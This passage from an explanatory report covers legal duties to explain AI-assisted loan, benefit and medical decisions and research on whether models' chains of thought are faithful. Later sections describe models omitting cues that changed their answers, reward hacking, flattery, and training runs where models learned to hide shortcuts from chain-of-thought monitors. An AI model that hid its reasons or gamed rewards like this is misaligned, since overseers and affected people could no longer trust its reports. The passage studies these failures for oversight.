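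So CK might never see the other customers' scores, while a judge could use them to test the company's account. This is sensible, since few customers could carry out such a test. The arrangement would need some adapting for a language model, because a judge would learn nothing from the model's parameters and would need an expert to run the model on altered files.

It is also slow. CK had a final decision in her favour in October 2019, but the Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025, more than five years later. Her case then had to return to the court in Vienna, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

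### Decisions that a person signs

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but a loan officer signs Ms Novak's refusal. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right may therefore still apply if the officer signs whatever the model recommends, but it probably doesn't if the officer really reconsiders each file.

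The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, fills part of this gap. The EU adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended text.

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, decide who is eligible for public benefits or healthcare services, price life and health insurance, or triage emergency patients. The Erste Bank prototype would fall outside the credit entry because it checks loans to companies.

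Human involvement does not take a system off the list. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, a commentary from the law firm DAC Beachcroft, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines only the system's intended purpose counts. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, can claim an exemption for systems that perform a narrow procedural task or merely prepare an assessment, if these pose no significant risk. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies. A vendor might try to claim that summarising Ms Novak's file is only preparation, but it would struggle to claim the same for a recommendation to refuse. The Act also denies the exemption to any system that profiles people.

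### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the system's technical means of explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose product has no such means could argue that it has nothing to describe. It would still have to show that deployers can interpret the output, but the Act does not define how well they must be able to do so.

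Article 14 also requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to interpret its output correctly, to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and to disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them. If Ms Novak's loan officer has four minutes per file and needs a manager's consent to depart from the model, the lender will find it hard to show that the officer has that authority.

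Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person affected by certain decisions demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human signed the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so a fully automated refusal remains a matter for the GDPR.

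Article 86 requires less explanation than CK won under the GDPR. Ms Novak's lender might write that a language model read her file and recommended refusal, and that a loan officer agreed because her payments would exceed 40% of her income. This describes the system's role and the main ground for the decision, but not what produced the model's recommendation. Article 86 has no clear equivalent to the words "actually applied". A court could still interpret "meaningful" as it did in the GDPR case, by considering what the person needs in order to object. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026) argues for that reading. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, wants explanations to let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

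Medicine falls largely outside Article 86 because the article is limited to Annex III, and AI in medical devices is high-risk under a different part of the Act, which covers regulated products. Under Article 86, a patient could demand an explanation if their place in an emergency queue depended on an AI system, but not if their doctor followed an AI diagnosis.

### When the European duties begin

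The amendment postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 and the other requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The start date of Article 86 is less certain. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113, which sets the dates, defers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the recital explaining the delay names the same sections. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page confirms. On that wording, the right to an explanation was not deferred and took effect on 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave before the amendment.

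There are two arguments for the later date. First, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is among those deferred. Second, Article 111 exempts operators, including deployers, from the whole Act for high-risk systems already in service when Chapter III starts to apply, unless someone significantly changes a system's design after that. Taken literally, this would exempt every Annex III system now in use from Article 86 until December 2027, and some for much longer. Public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for their systems, but private lenders have none.

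An applicant refused today could argue for the earlier date, but the exemption in Article 111 is hard to overcome. No official statement seems to settle which date applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a detailed guide to the new dates, does not mention Article 86. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim, though it may change too. Kowalski notes that in August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a second proposal, which would amend the GDPR.

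### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American borrowers have an older and more specific right. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant missed a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The regulation's official commentary requires the stated reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not omit a principal reason just because the applicant would find it puzzling. These duties apply whether a person, a scorecard or a language model assessed the application.

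Like the European ruling, Regulation B requires explanations to be faithful, but it requires much less detail. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough even if the applicant cannot tell whether five years was too short. A letter to Ms Novak might give "excessive obligations in relation to income" as the reason. That is specific, and it would be accurate if the ratio drove the refusal, but she would still not learn about the twelve months. If the late payment drove the refusal, the letter would give the wrong reason, and the lender might not know it.

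The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed such cases in two circulars. In the first, issued in 2022, it said that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm to excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. In the second, issued in 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the CFPB's sample form when that item did not reflect the real reason. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

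Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the withdrawal did not change the regulation. But it removed the clearest official statement that using an opaque model does not excuse a lender from this duty. A lender that uses a language model must now judge for itself how good its evidence about the model's reasons needs to be. It can avoid much of this difficulty by using the model only to extract figures from the file and ordinary software to apply the policy. The reasons then come from rules that the lender can read, although a wrongly extracted figure would still lead to a wrong result.

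### What bank supervisors ask for

Supervisors focus more on whether a bank's models are sound than on the individual applicant. In April 2026, the three main US banking agencies replaced the model risk guidance in use since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 describes how a bank should validate a model. Staff examine its design and assumptions, compare its output with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who understand the model, are independent of its developers, and have enough standing to get changes made. Explanation has a modest role. For models whose theory is hard to assess, the guidance mentions interpretability measures or comparison with other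 models as more practical ways to check that the design is sound.

A footnote in the guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, including language models, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. Banks are to use their own risk management to decide what controls these systems need. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software. If Ms Novak's lender were a large American bank, SR 26-2 would cover a conventional statistical scorecard for loans like hers, but not the language model that recommended refusal or a spreadsheet that recalculated her ratio.

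The exclusion of language models from SR 26-2 has a limited effect. SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. Banks are free to apply the same methods to language models, but they have no agreed standard for doing so, and supervisors have no shared text to compare with a bank's own account of its controls.

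By contrast, Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers explicitly counts AI and machine-learning methods as models in the model risk guideline it finalised in September 2025, which takes effect in May 2027. The guideline covers both industries, so similar expectations will apply to a model that prices an insurance policy and one that assesses a loan.

### Recommendations that a clinician can check

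In the United States, whether medical software is regulated as a device can depend on whether its outputs are explained. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted certain software that gives recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, even if its outputs are well explained.

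A language model might recommend halving a drug dose for a patient with kidney disease. If it shows the patient's lab result, the passage from the prescribing guideline and the calculation that connects them, a doctor can check each step. The doctor has much less to check if the explanation is only a paragraph calling the dose "appropriate given the patient's renal function".

This test requires something other than faithfulness. The doctor needs a basis good enough to support their own judgement, and a sound medical argument could provide that even if it played no part in producing the output. This may be acceptable for the patient, since the dose is right if the argument is right. The danger is that the argument leaves out something important. For example, a doctor who reviews a well-documented argument for halving the dose may not think of a second drug that makes even half the dose unsafe.

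The exemption also assumes that doctors review the basis for a recommendation. The law can require software to make this review possible, but a busy doctor may still accept the recommendation without doing it. Experiments with clinicians give some evidence of how often this happens.

### What a deployer can obtain from the vendor

Most of these duties fall on the organisation that deals with the affected person, and that organisation often rents its model. The phone operator in CK's case also bought its assessment, but the duty to explain fell on the company that had produced the score and knew the method. A lender that runs a rented language model on its own files would normally be responsible itself under the GDPR, so it would have to explain a procedure whose central part it cannot inspect.

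SR 26-2 acknowledges that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but it still expects them to understand the design and performance of what they buy and to monitor the results. This is demanding but feasible for a conventional credit model. A bank can compare predicted and actual defaults.

The AI Act goes further, but leaves a large gap. A lender that uses a general-purpose chatbot to assess borrowers can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, report known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do this. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it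 to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, but it is doubtful how much a small lender could get from a large AI company.

Without the vendor's help, a lender can store every prompt and answer, record which version of the model it used, rerun files with one fact changed, and recalculate the outcome from its written policy. It cannot read the model's activations or search the training data unless the vendor allows it. If the vendor replaces the model, earlier tests no longer describe the system in use, and the lender may be unable to reproduce a decision that an applicant contests a year later. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, which could be too short for such an applicant. Banks have to keep theirs with the other records that financial law requires.

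### What an organisation owes the person it refuses

Behind these rules lie different views of what a refused person should get.

On the most demanding view, an organisation must explain the computation itself. The Austrian expert's list comes close to this. The argument for this view is that only the computation can reveal an influence that the organisation does not know about or would rather not admit. The demand is reasonable for a scorecard with a dozen factors. For a language model, the literal equivalent of the expert's formula is the model's parameters, and handing those over would fail the Court's test of intelligibility. An organisation can realistically provide test results, such as whether the recommendation changes when the late payment or the applicant's surname is changed. These results are only a partial account of the computation, but they are the kind of evidence needed when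 someone suspects discrimination.

Others would accept a justification, meaning a demonstration that the decision is correct under the applicable rule. (Huang and Grote use the word for the separate question of whether to use a model at all.) This works well for Ms Novak, because anyone who recalculates the ratio as the policy requires will see that the refusal is wrong, and the lender can do this without access to the model. Justification works less well where the rule leaves room for judgement, because an organisation can then usually find a defensible reason for whatever the model recommended. Regulation B requires lenders to give the factors they actually considered in order to stop them from doing this.

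On a third view, what an organisation owes depends on what the person wants to do, so it must provide the evidence they need to contest the decision. This is close to the Court's reasoning and to BEUC's position. Under Huang and Grote's standard, which requires only enough to trigger a review, Ms Novak would need just the income figure, the period it covers and the text of the policy.

This view relies too much on individuals. Many refused applicants will not be as persistent as CK, and some grounds for complaint, such as unequal treatment, can be found only by someone with access to many files. Article 77 of the AI Act helps by letting public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation about high-risk systems through the supervising authority. If the documents do not settle the matter, these bodies can ask the authority to organise technical tests.

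Some would drop individual explanations if the system has a proven record. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. SR 26-2 takes a broadly similar approach, which covers a point the other views leave out: a clear explanation does not make a poor model fit for use. But a record describes performance across a population, and a validation report gives wrongly refused applicants no way to show that the model erred in their case. Regulated lenders also cannot rely on a proven record alone, because both Regulation B and the GDPR give rights to the individual.

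When a written rule governs the case, a justification together with the data behind it seems most useful to a refused person, and is also easiest for a deployer to produce. It satisfies the legal demand for the reasons actually applied only if the rule really determined the outcome, which is a good argument for building systems in which it does. When the decision involves discretion, or discrimination is suspected, the organisation or an authority has to test the model itself. A validated record should be in place before anyone justifies the decision or tests the model.

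The table sets out the main duties by audience.

| Audience | Duty | Content required |
|---|---|---|
| Person subject to a fully automated decision, EU | GDPR, Article 15, as interpreted in CK's case | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in concise and plain form |
| Person subject to a decision based on an Annex III system, EU | AI Act, Article 86; in force since August 2026 or from December 2027, depending on the reading | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
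| Refused credit applicant, US | Regulation B | Specific principal reasons that reflect the factors actually considered |
| Deployer and its overseers, EU | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14; from December 2027 for Annex III systems | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, and what staff need to interpret and override the output |
| Clinician, US | Condition for exemption from device regulation | The basis of a recommendation, in a form that the clinician can review independently |
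| Data protection authority or court, EU | GDPR, as interpreted in CK's case | Information that the company considers a trade secret or that concerns other people |
| Body protecting fundamental rights, EU | AI Act, Article 77 | Documentation on Annex III systems and, if that is insufficient, technical tests |
| Bank supervisor, US | SR 26-2; not enforceable and excludes generative AI | Evidence of sound design, validation and continuing performance |

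## Tests of the reasons a model gives for its own answers

Ms Novak's lender could look for the model's reasons in the text the model wrote before it recommended refusal. Where EU law requires the lender to describe the principles it actually applied, that text is useful only if it is faithful to how the model reached its recommendation, which the lender cannot tell by reading it. Researchers test faithfulness by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes with it, or asking pairs of questions whose answers must agree.

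### Planting a cue in the prompt

Turpin and colleagues introduced the cue test in 2023 by adding misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their chains of thought contained justifications for the new answers and no mention of the cue.

A lender could run the same test on 100 old loan files. It first runs the model on each file and records the recommendation. It then adds one sentence to every file, "The branch manager expects a refusal", and runs the model again. Suppose that 30 recommendations change from approval to refusal. Nothing else in the files is different, so the sentence probably caused the change. If the reasoning says in 12 of those 30 cases that the manager's view counted, the rate of acknowledgement is

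$$\frac{12}{30} = 40\%.$$

In the other 18 cases, the reasoning gives only other grounds, perhaps high debts or a late payment, although the same facts had not led to refusal before.

The 70 unchanged files matter too, because a model could score 100% by mentioning the manager every time. Suppose the reasoning wrongly claims to follow the manager in 7 of them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, combine the two rates in a geometric mean. Here that is the share of real influences the reasoning reveals, 40%, and the share of unaffected cases without a false claim, 90%:

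$$\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.90} = 0.60.$$

Chance can also distort the result. A model that samples its answers might have switched 3 of the 100 files to refusal even without the added sentence. In those 3 cases, explanations that leave out the manager would be accurate, so the rate would be 12 out of 27, or 44%.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues added six kinds of cue to exam questions. They tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

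Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue and then again with each of six cues that pointed to a wrong option, which made 41,832 runs in all. One cue merely reordered the options and had little effect. The other five moved 10,276 answers to the wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost nothing to do with a model's size. It did depend on the cue:

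| Cue, pointing to a wrong option | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledges the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

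Models acknowledged cues that looked like cheating more often than they acknowledged social pressure. A branch manager's opinion resembles the professor's opinion more than a stolen answer key, so the average of 69.7% may overstate the rate a lender would see. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

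### Altering the reasoning

Even if the reasoning mentions every cue, the rest of it may have had no effect on the answer. To check this, researchers edit the chain of thought and let the model continue to an answer, which works only when the reasoning comes before the answer. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models, and found that the reasoning affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

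Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, built a benchmark of 7,186 problems for this purpose, each paired with a flawed piece of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. The researchers first let a model solve the problem, giving an output $o$. They then put the flawed reasoning at the start of the model's own chain of thought and let it continue, giving a second output $o'$. The model passes if

$$\chi(o)=1 \;\wedge\; \chi(o')=1 \;\wedge\; \kappa(o,o')=1.$$

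The first two conditions require consistency, meaning that the reasoning and answer must support the same conclusion or the text must say what was wrong with the earlier part. The third, $\kappa$, requires that the insertion changed the conclusion of the later reasoning or of the answer.

Suppose a model correctly averages Ms Novak's income over two years, gets 37.5% and recommends approval. The researchers insert reasoning that uses twelve months, gets 44% and concludes that the lender should refuse. If the model then recommends refusal, it passes, because its answer follows from the inserted reasoning, even though the answer is wrong. If it recommends approval without comment, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction, it fails.

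Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the cases failed. Qwen3-32B had the highest pass rate (73.3%) and Magistral-Small the lowest (26.1%). Models passed more often on legal decisions (70%) than on mathematics (28%) or code (24%). Han and colleagues suggest that a wrong step in mathematics or code forces the model to change course, giving it more opportunities for silent corrections.

A model can fail this test by doing what most lenders would want. If it points out the twelve-month mistake and returns to its original recommendation, it satisfies the consistency conditions but not $\kappa$, so it also fails under the definition above. A model may also treat the inserted text differently from reasoning it wrote itself.

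In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time, which avoids inserting foreign text, and recorded how often the answer changed, a rate they call necessity. They tested 16 models, including commercial ones, mostly on a few hundred examples per task. Necessity was between 74% and 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks. It was 0.1% for GPT-5.4 when the model judged whether film reviews were positive. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answer less than 2% of the time on 486 medical questions.

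Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative when it also fails to improve accuracy. Low necessity alone does not justify the term. Written reasoning as a whole was clearly essential to Kimi-K2.5, which solved 96% of mathematics problems with it and 2% without it, yet removing a single sentence changed the model's answer only about 1% of the time. One explanation is that the reasoning repeats information. If a chain of thought says that "payments take 44% of income" and then that "44% exceeds the 40% cap", removing either sentence still leaves the 44% figure in the other.

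A changed answer is also a crude measure, because a model can become less sure without changing its mind. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measured confidence. They corrupted one step, cut off everything after it, and compared the margin $\text{LD}$ between the model's scores for the correct answer and for its strongest rival:

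$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100.$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. On school mathematics, two of the three small models tested scored above 96, so their answers depended heavily on the reasoning. Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 on logic problems, although it got 99% of them right. The negative score means that it became more confident in the correct answer when its reasoning was corrupted. Across models and tasks, the corrupted step with the greatest effect tended to lie 70–85% of the way through the chain, and later steps added little.

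### Asking questions whose answers must agree

Paired questions can test a model's reasons without an artificial cue or access to its reasoning. A benefits office could ask a model whether a claimant's savings exceed the legal limit and, in a separate run, whether they are at or below it. If the model says yes both times and gives a fluent reason for each answer, the office can tell that at least one of the reasons is faulty, even without knowing the true amount.

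Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument for training models to be consistent, write such tests in a general form. $R$ is a relation between two inputs, $S$ is the relation that should then hold between the outputs, and

$$\phi = \mathbf{1}[\,R(x_1,x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)\,] - 1$$

is 0 for a consistent pair and −1 for an inconsistent one. In the savings example, $R$ says that the questions are opposites and $S$ says that the answers are too. If the two inputs are the same loan file with different surnames, $S$ says that the recommendations match.

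In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues used reversed comparisons of this sort, asking models whether A is less than B and whether B is greater than A, and found unfaithful reasoning in these more natural conditions too. The method also works on self-explanations. In 2019, Camburu and colleagues got models to produce contradictory explanations by making an inconsequential change to the prompt.

Consistent answers to a pair of questions are weaker evidence about a model's stated reason than contradictory answers are. A model that always refuses people with a late payment, but always cites the debt ratio, will answer both questions consistently even though the debt ratio isn't the reason for its refusals. A contradiction may also come from random sampling, so a careful tester repeats each question several times.

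A stricter version compares a model's description of its own behaviour with its actual behaviour. The lender could ask the model whether it would still refuse Ms Novak without the late payment, then delete the late payment from the file and run it again. Hase and Potts cite a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own outputs more accurately than other models could. This counts against Sarkar's view that a model explaining its answer has no access to the process that produced it. But predicting an output is easier than explaining it, and a model that predicts its own outputs well in one setting may not do so on a loan file.

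### Why the rates differ so much

Four of these studies tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with very different results.

| Study | What counts as success | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Young | The reasoning acknowledges a cue that changed the answer | 84.9% |
| Hase and Potts, before training | A second model can tell from the reasoning that the cue changed the answer | 12% on logic questions |
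| Han and colleagues | The output stays coherent after an inserted error, and the error has some effect | 27.5% |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Removing one sentence changes the answer | 0.3% on film reviews, 10.9% on mathematics |

The last two tests measure something different from the first two, so 84.9% and 0.3% do not contradict each other. A model can mention every cue and still write far more sentences than its answer depends on.

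The gap between the two cue tests is harder to explain. Young's cues were unusually explicit, which probably made them easier to mention. The questions also differed, and the second model in Hase and Potts's test had to predict the answer without the cue, so a passing mention of the cue might not be enough. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in *Lie to Me*, compared with 39% in the 2025 study. Young gives similar reasons for this difference and adds that the model may have changed between the two studies.

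The results also depend on how the outputs are scored. Young scored the same outputs a second time with a keyword search, followed by a panel of three language models for unclear cases. The average rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the figure for the professor cue rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The professor figure rose because the search accepted any mention of the professor's opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but presents the same answer as independently reached would pass the search and could fail with the judge.

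The studies also disagree about reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards outputs for their results. Basu and Chakraborty found the highest necessity in models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and concluded that such training makes reasoning faithful. Han and colleagues found that it lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% in one family of small models and from 61% to 51% in another. Their comparison is the better evidence on training, because the models within each family were otherwise much alike. Basu and Chakraborty compared models from different companies, and had to infer how xAI's Grok-4 was trained from its behaviour. Both sets of measurements could still be right, because reinforcement learning may make a model rely more on its reasoning and also make it quicker to abandon a bad step with no mention of the change.

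A rate from one of these studies is therefore of little use to a deployer who doesn't know which test, task and judge produced it. None of the studies used loan files.

### A training run that penalised written reasoning

Developers can unintentionally make a model's reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the grading also covered the model's written reasoning, so mentioning a shortcut could lower its reward. Taking such a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means earning a good grade without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but does not work.

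The figures come from a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, 100 at the start became 126 at the end. The number that the model discussed openly then fell only from 89 to 80, much less than the 61% might suggest, while the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who had monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

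Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so grading the reasoning probably caused the fall. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect might differ in a large run.

OpenAI had already produced a similar effect in an experiment, described in the 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*. The researchers used a second model to read an agent's reasoning and made that model's verdict part of the agent's reward. A little of this training improved the agent's behaviour, but with more of it, the agent learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning while still taking shortcuts.

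OpenAI and Anthropic have each accidentally graded models' written reasoning during training. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's report on such a mistake. OpenAI used the grader responsible in 1.5% of the trajectories, or single attempts at a task, in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood points out that even rare penalties could teach a model to leave specific information, such as a misaligned goal, out of its reasoning without affecting its score on general tests of how well people can monitor that reasoning. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood criticises Anthropic for repeating this type of error.

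The same could happen with discrimination. A vendor that penalises a model for mentioning an applicant's surname will get reasoning that doesn't mention surnames, but the lender cannot tell from that reasoning whether the surname still affects the recommendation. To find out, the lender would have to change the surname and run the file again.

### Training for more faithful reasoning

Asking a model to be more faithful has little effect. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each of its steps was necessary, it wrote more steps, but step necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

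Hase and Potts trained for it instead. Their method rewards reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict what the first model would answer on a changed input. For cues it works as follows:

1. The researchers run the model on a question with a cue and on the same question without it.
2. The simulator reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
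3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning to state the influence of the cue, with up to ten attempts until the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning $r^+$ more likely and the misleading reasoning $r^-$ less likely.

The last step minimises

$$-R\log p(r^+,y^+\mid x)\;-\;\lambda R\log\bigl(1-p(r^-,y^-\mid x)+\epsilon\bigr),$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers that go with each text, $R$ weights an example by how much the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite.

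With planted cues, the method raised the combined score by about 35 points. On logic questions, the simulator detected 12% of the cues that changed gpt-oss-120b's answer before training. After training, it detected 87% and gave false alarms in fewer than 3% of unaffected cases.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which their husband had been saving, and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model reasoned that this was a minor matter and agreed. After training, it wrote that such behaviour is usually considered unacceptable and that it would adjust its response to fit the user's view, then gave the same answer. As Hase and Potts intended, the training made the model reveal its flattery in its reasoning but did not stop the flattery. They wanted the text to show what the model relied on, whether or not it should have.

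Without planted cues, the gain was only 2 points. For this test, a language model varied benchmark questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least", and the simulator predicted the answers to the new versions. On two of the four main datasets, one of them legal, the gain came from more predictable answers, since a simulator that never saw the reasoning also improved. There was no gain on a general knowledge benchmark.

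The 2 points are probably the better guide to ordinary use, because a loan file seldom contains a sentence as blunt as a planted cue. Skill with cues did not carry over to the variations, and it was uneven even among cues. Training raised one large model's combined score from 34% to 72% for cues that favored an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that opposed one. This suggests that the model learned to report certain kinds of influence rather than influences in general. Still, the method would suit a lender that knows which influences it is worried about. The lender could train the model on files with managers' notes or surnames added, then test it on other files.

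Another approach is to build faithfulness into the system's design. Young describes a 2023 system by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program produces the answer. The program faithfully shows how the answer followed from the translation, though the model could still have translated the question wrongly. This would work for Ms Novak's debt ratio, where the error would show up as a 12 in place of a 24, but it can't be used to judge whether her business is sound.

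### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

In *Chain-of-thought is not explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of a model's behaviour. Much of the later evidence supports them. Models leave out influences that changed their answers, write steps they don't need, and correct mistakes silently. Studies of models' internal activity also support the argument. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that concepts inside a model that influence its answer do not always appear in its written reasoning.

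Other researchers use chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. They don't need the text to be a complete account, as long as it often reveals the misbehaviour. In *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model as that model wrote code. This could detect reward hacking far more effectively than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they want the text for different purposes. In the made-up numbers from the cue test, for example, the manager's note changed 30 of the 100 recommendations. The reasoning mentioned following the note in 19 cases, and the note had changed the recommendation in 12 of those (63%). The reasoning didn't mention the note in the other 81 cases, and the note had changed the recommendation in 18 of those (22%). A mention therefore raises the probability that the note mattered from 30% to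 63%, but the lack of one lowers it only to 22%. A lender that reads thousands of chains of thought would find the problem quickly, but an applicant would learn very little from a file that doesn't mention the manager.

Better rates would also help the applicant. In the best result of Hase and Potts, the reasoning revealed 87% of real influences and falsely reported one in 3% of the other cases. At those rates, if the reasoning didn't mention an influence, the probability that it had affected the decision would fall from 30% to about 5%. That would be useful evidence, but only about influences that someone had thought to train for and test.

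Barez and colleagues are right for Ms Novak's purposes. A chain of thought is useful for suggesting possible reasons for the loan refusal, which the lender can test by changing details in her file, but it is a poor basis for explaining the decision to her.

A model's written reasoning may also become a poorer source of explanations over time. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs, which are how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Better pretraining and some design changes strengthen the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can strengthen the second. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The trend may be uneven. According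 to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not yet exist.

Most of these tests also use the model's full reasoning. Lenders and other users of commercial models usually see only a summary, which can leave out the one sentence that mentions the manager. Companies often prevent outsiders from editing a model's reasoning, so Han and colleagues had to limit their main results to open models.

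In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation: the prompt told the models to select exactly one option, which gave them little reason to discuss anything else. Either way, a loan officer who reads only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements counted in the published rates.

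## Experiments that read a model's internal activity

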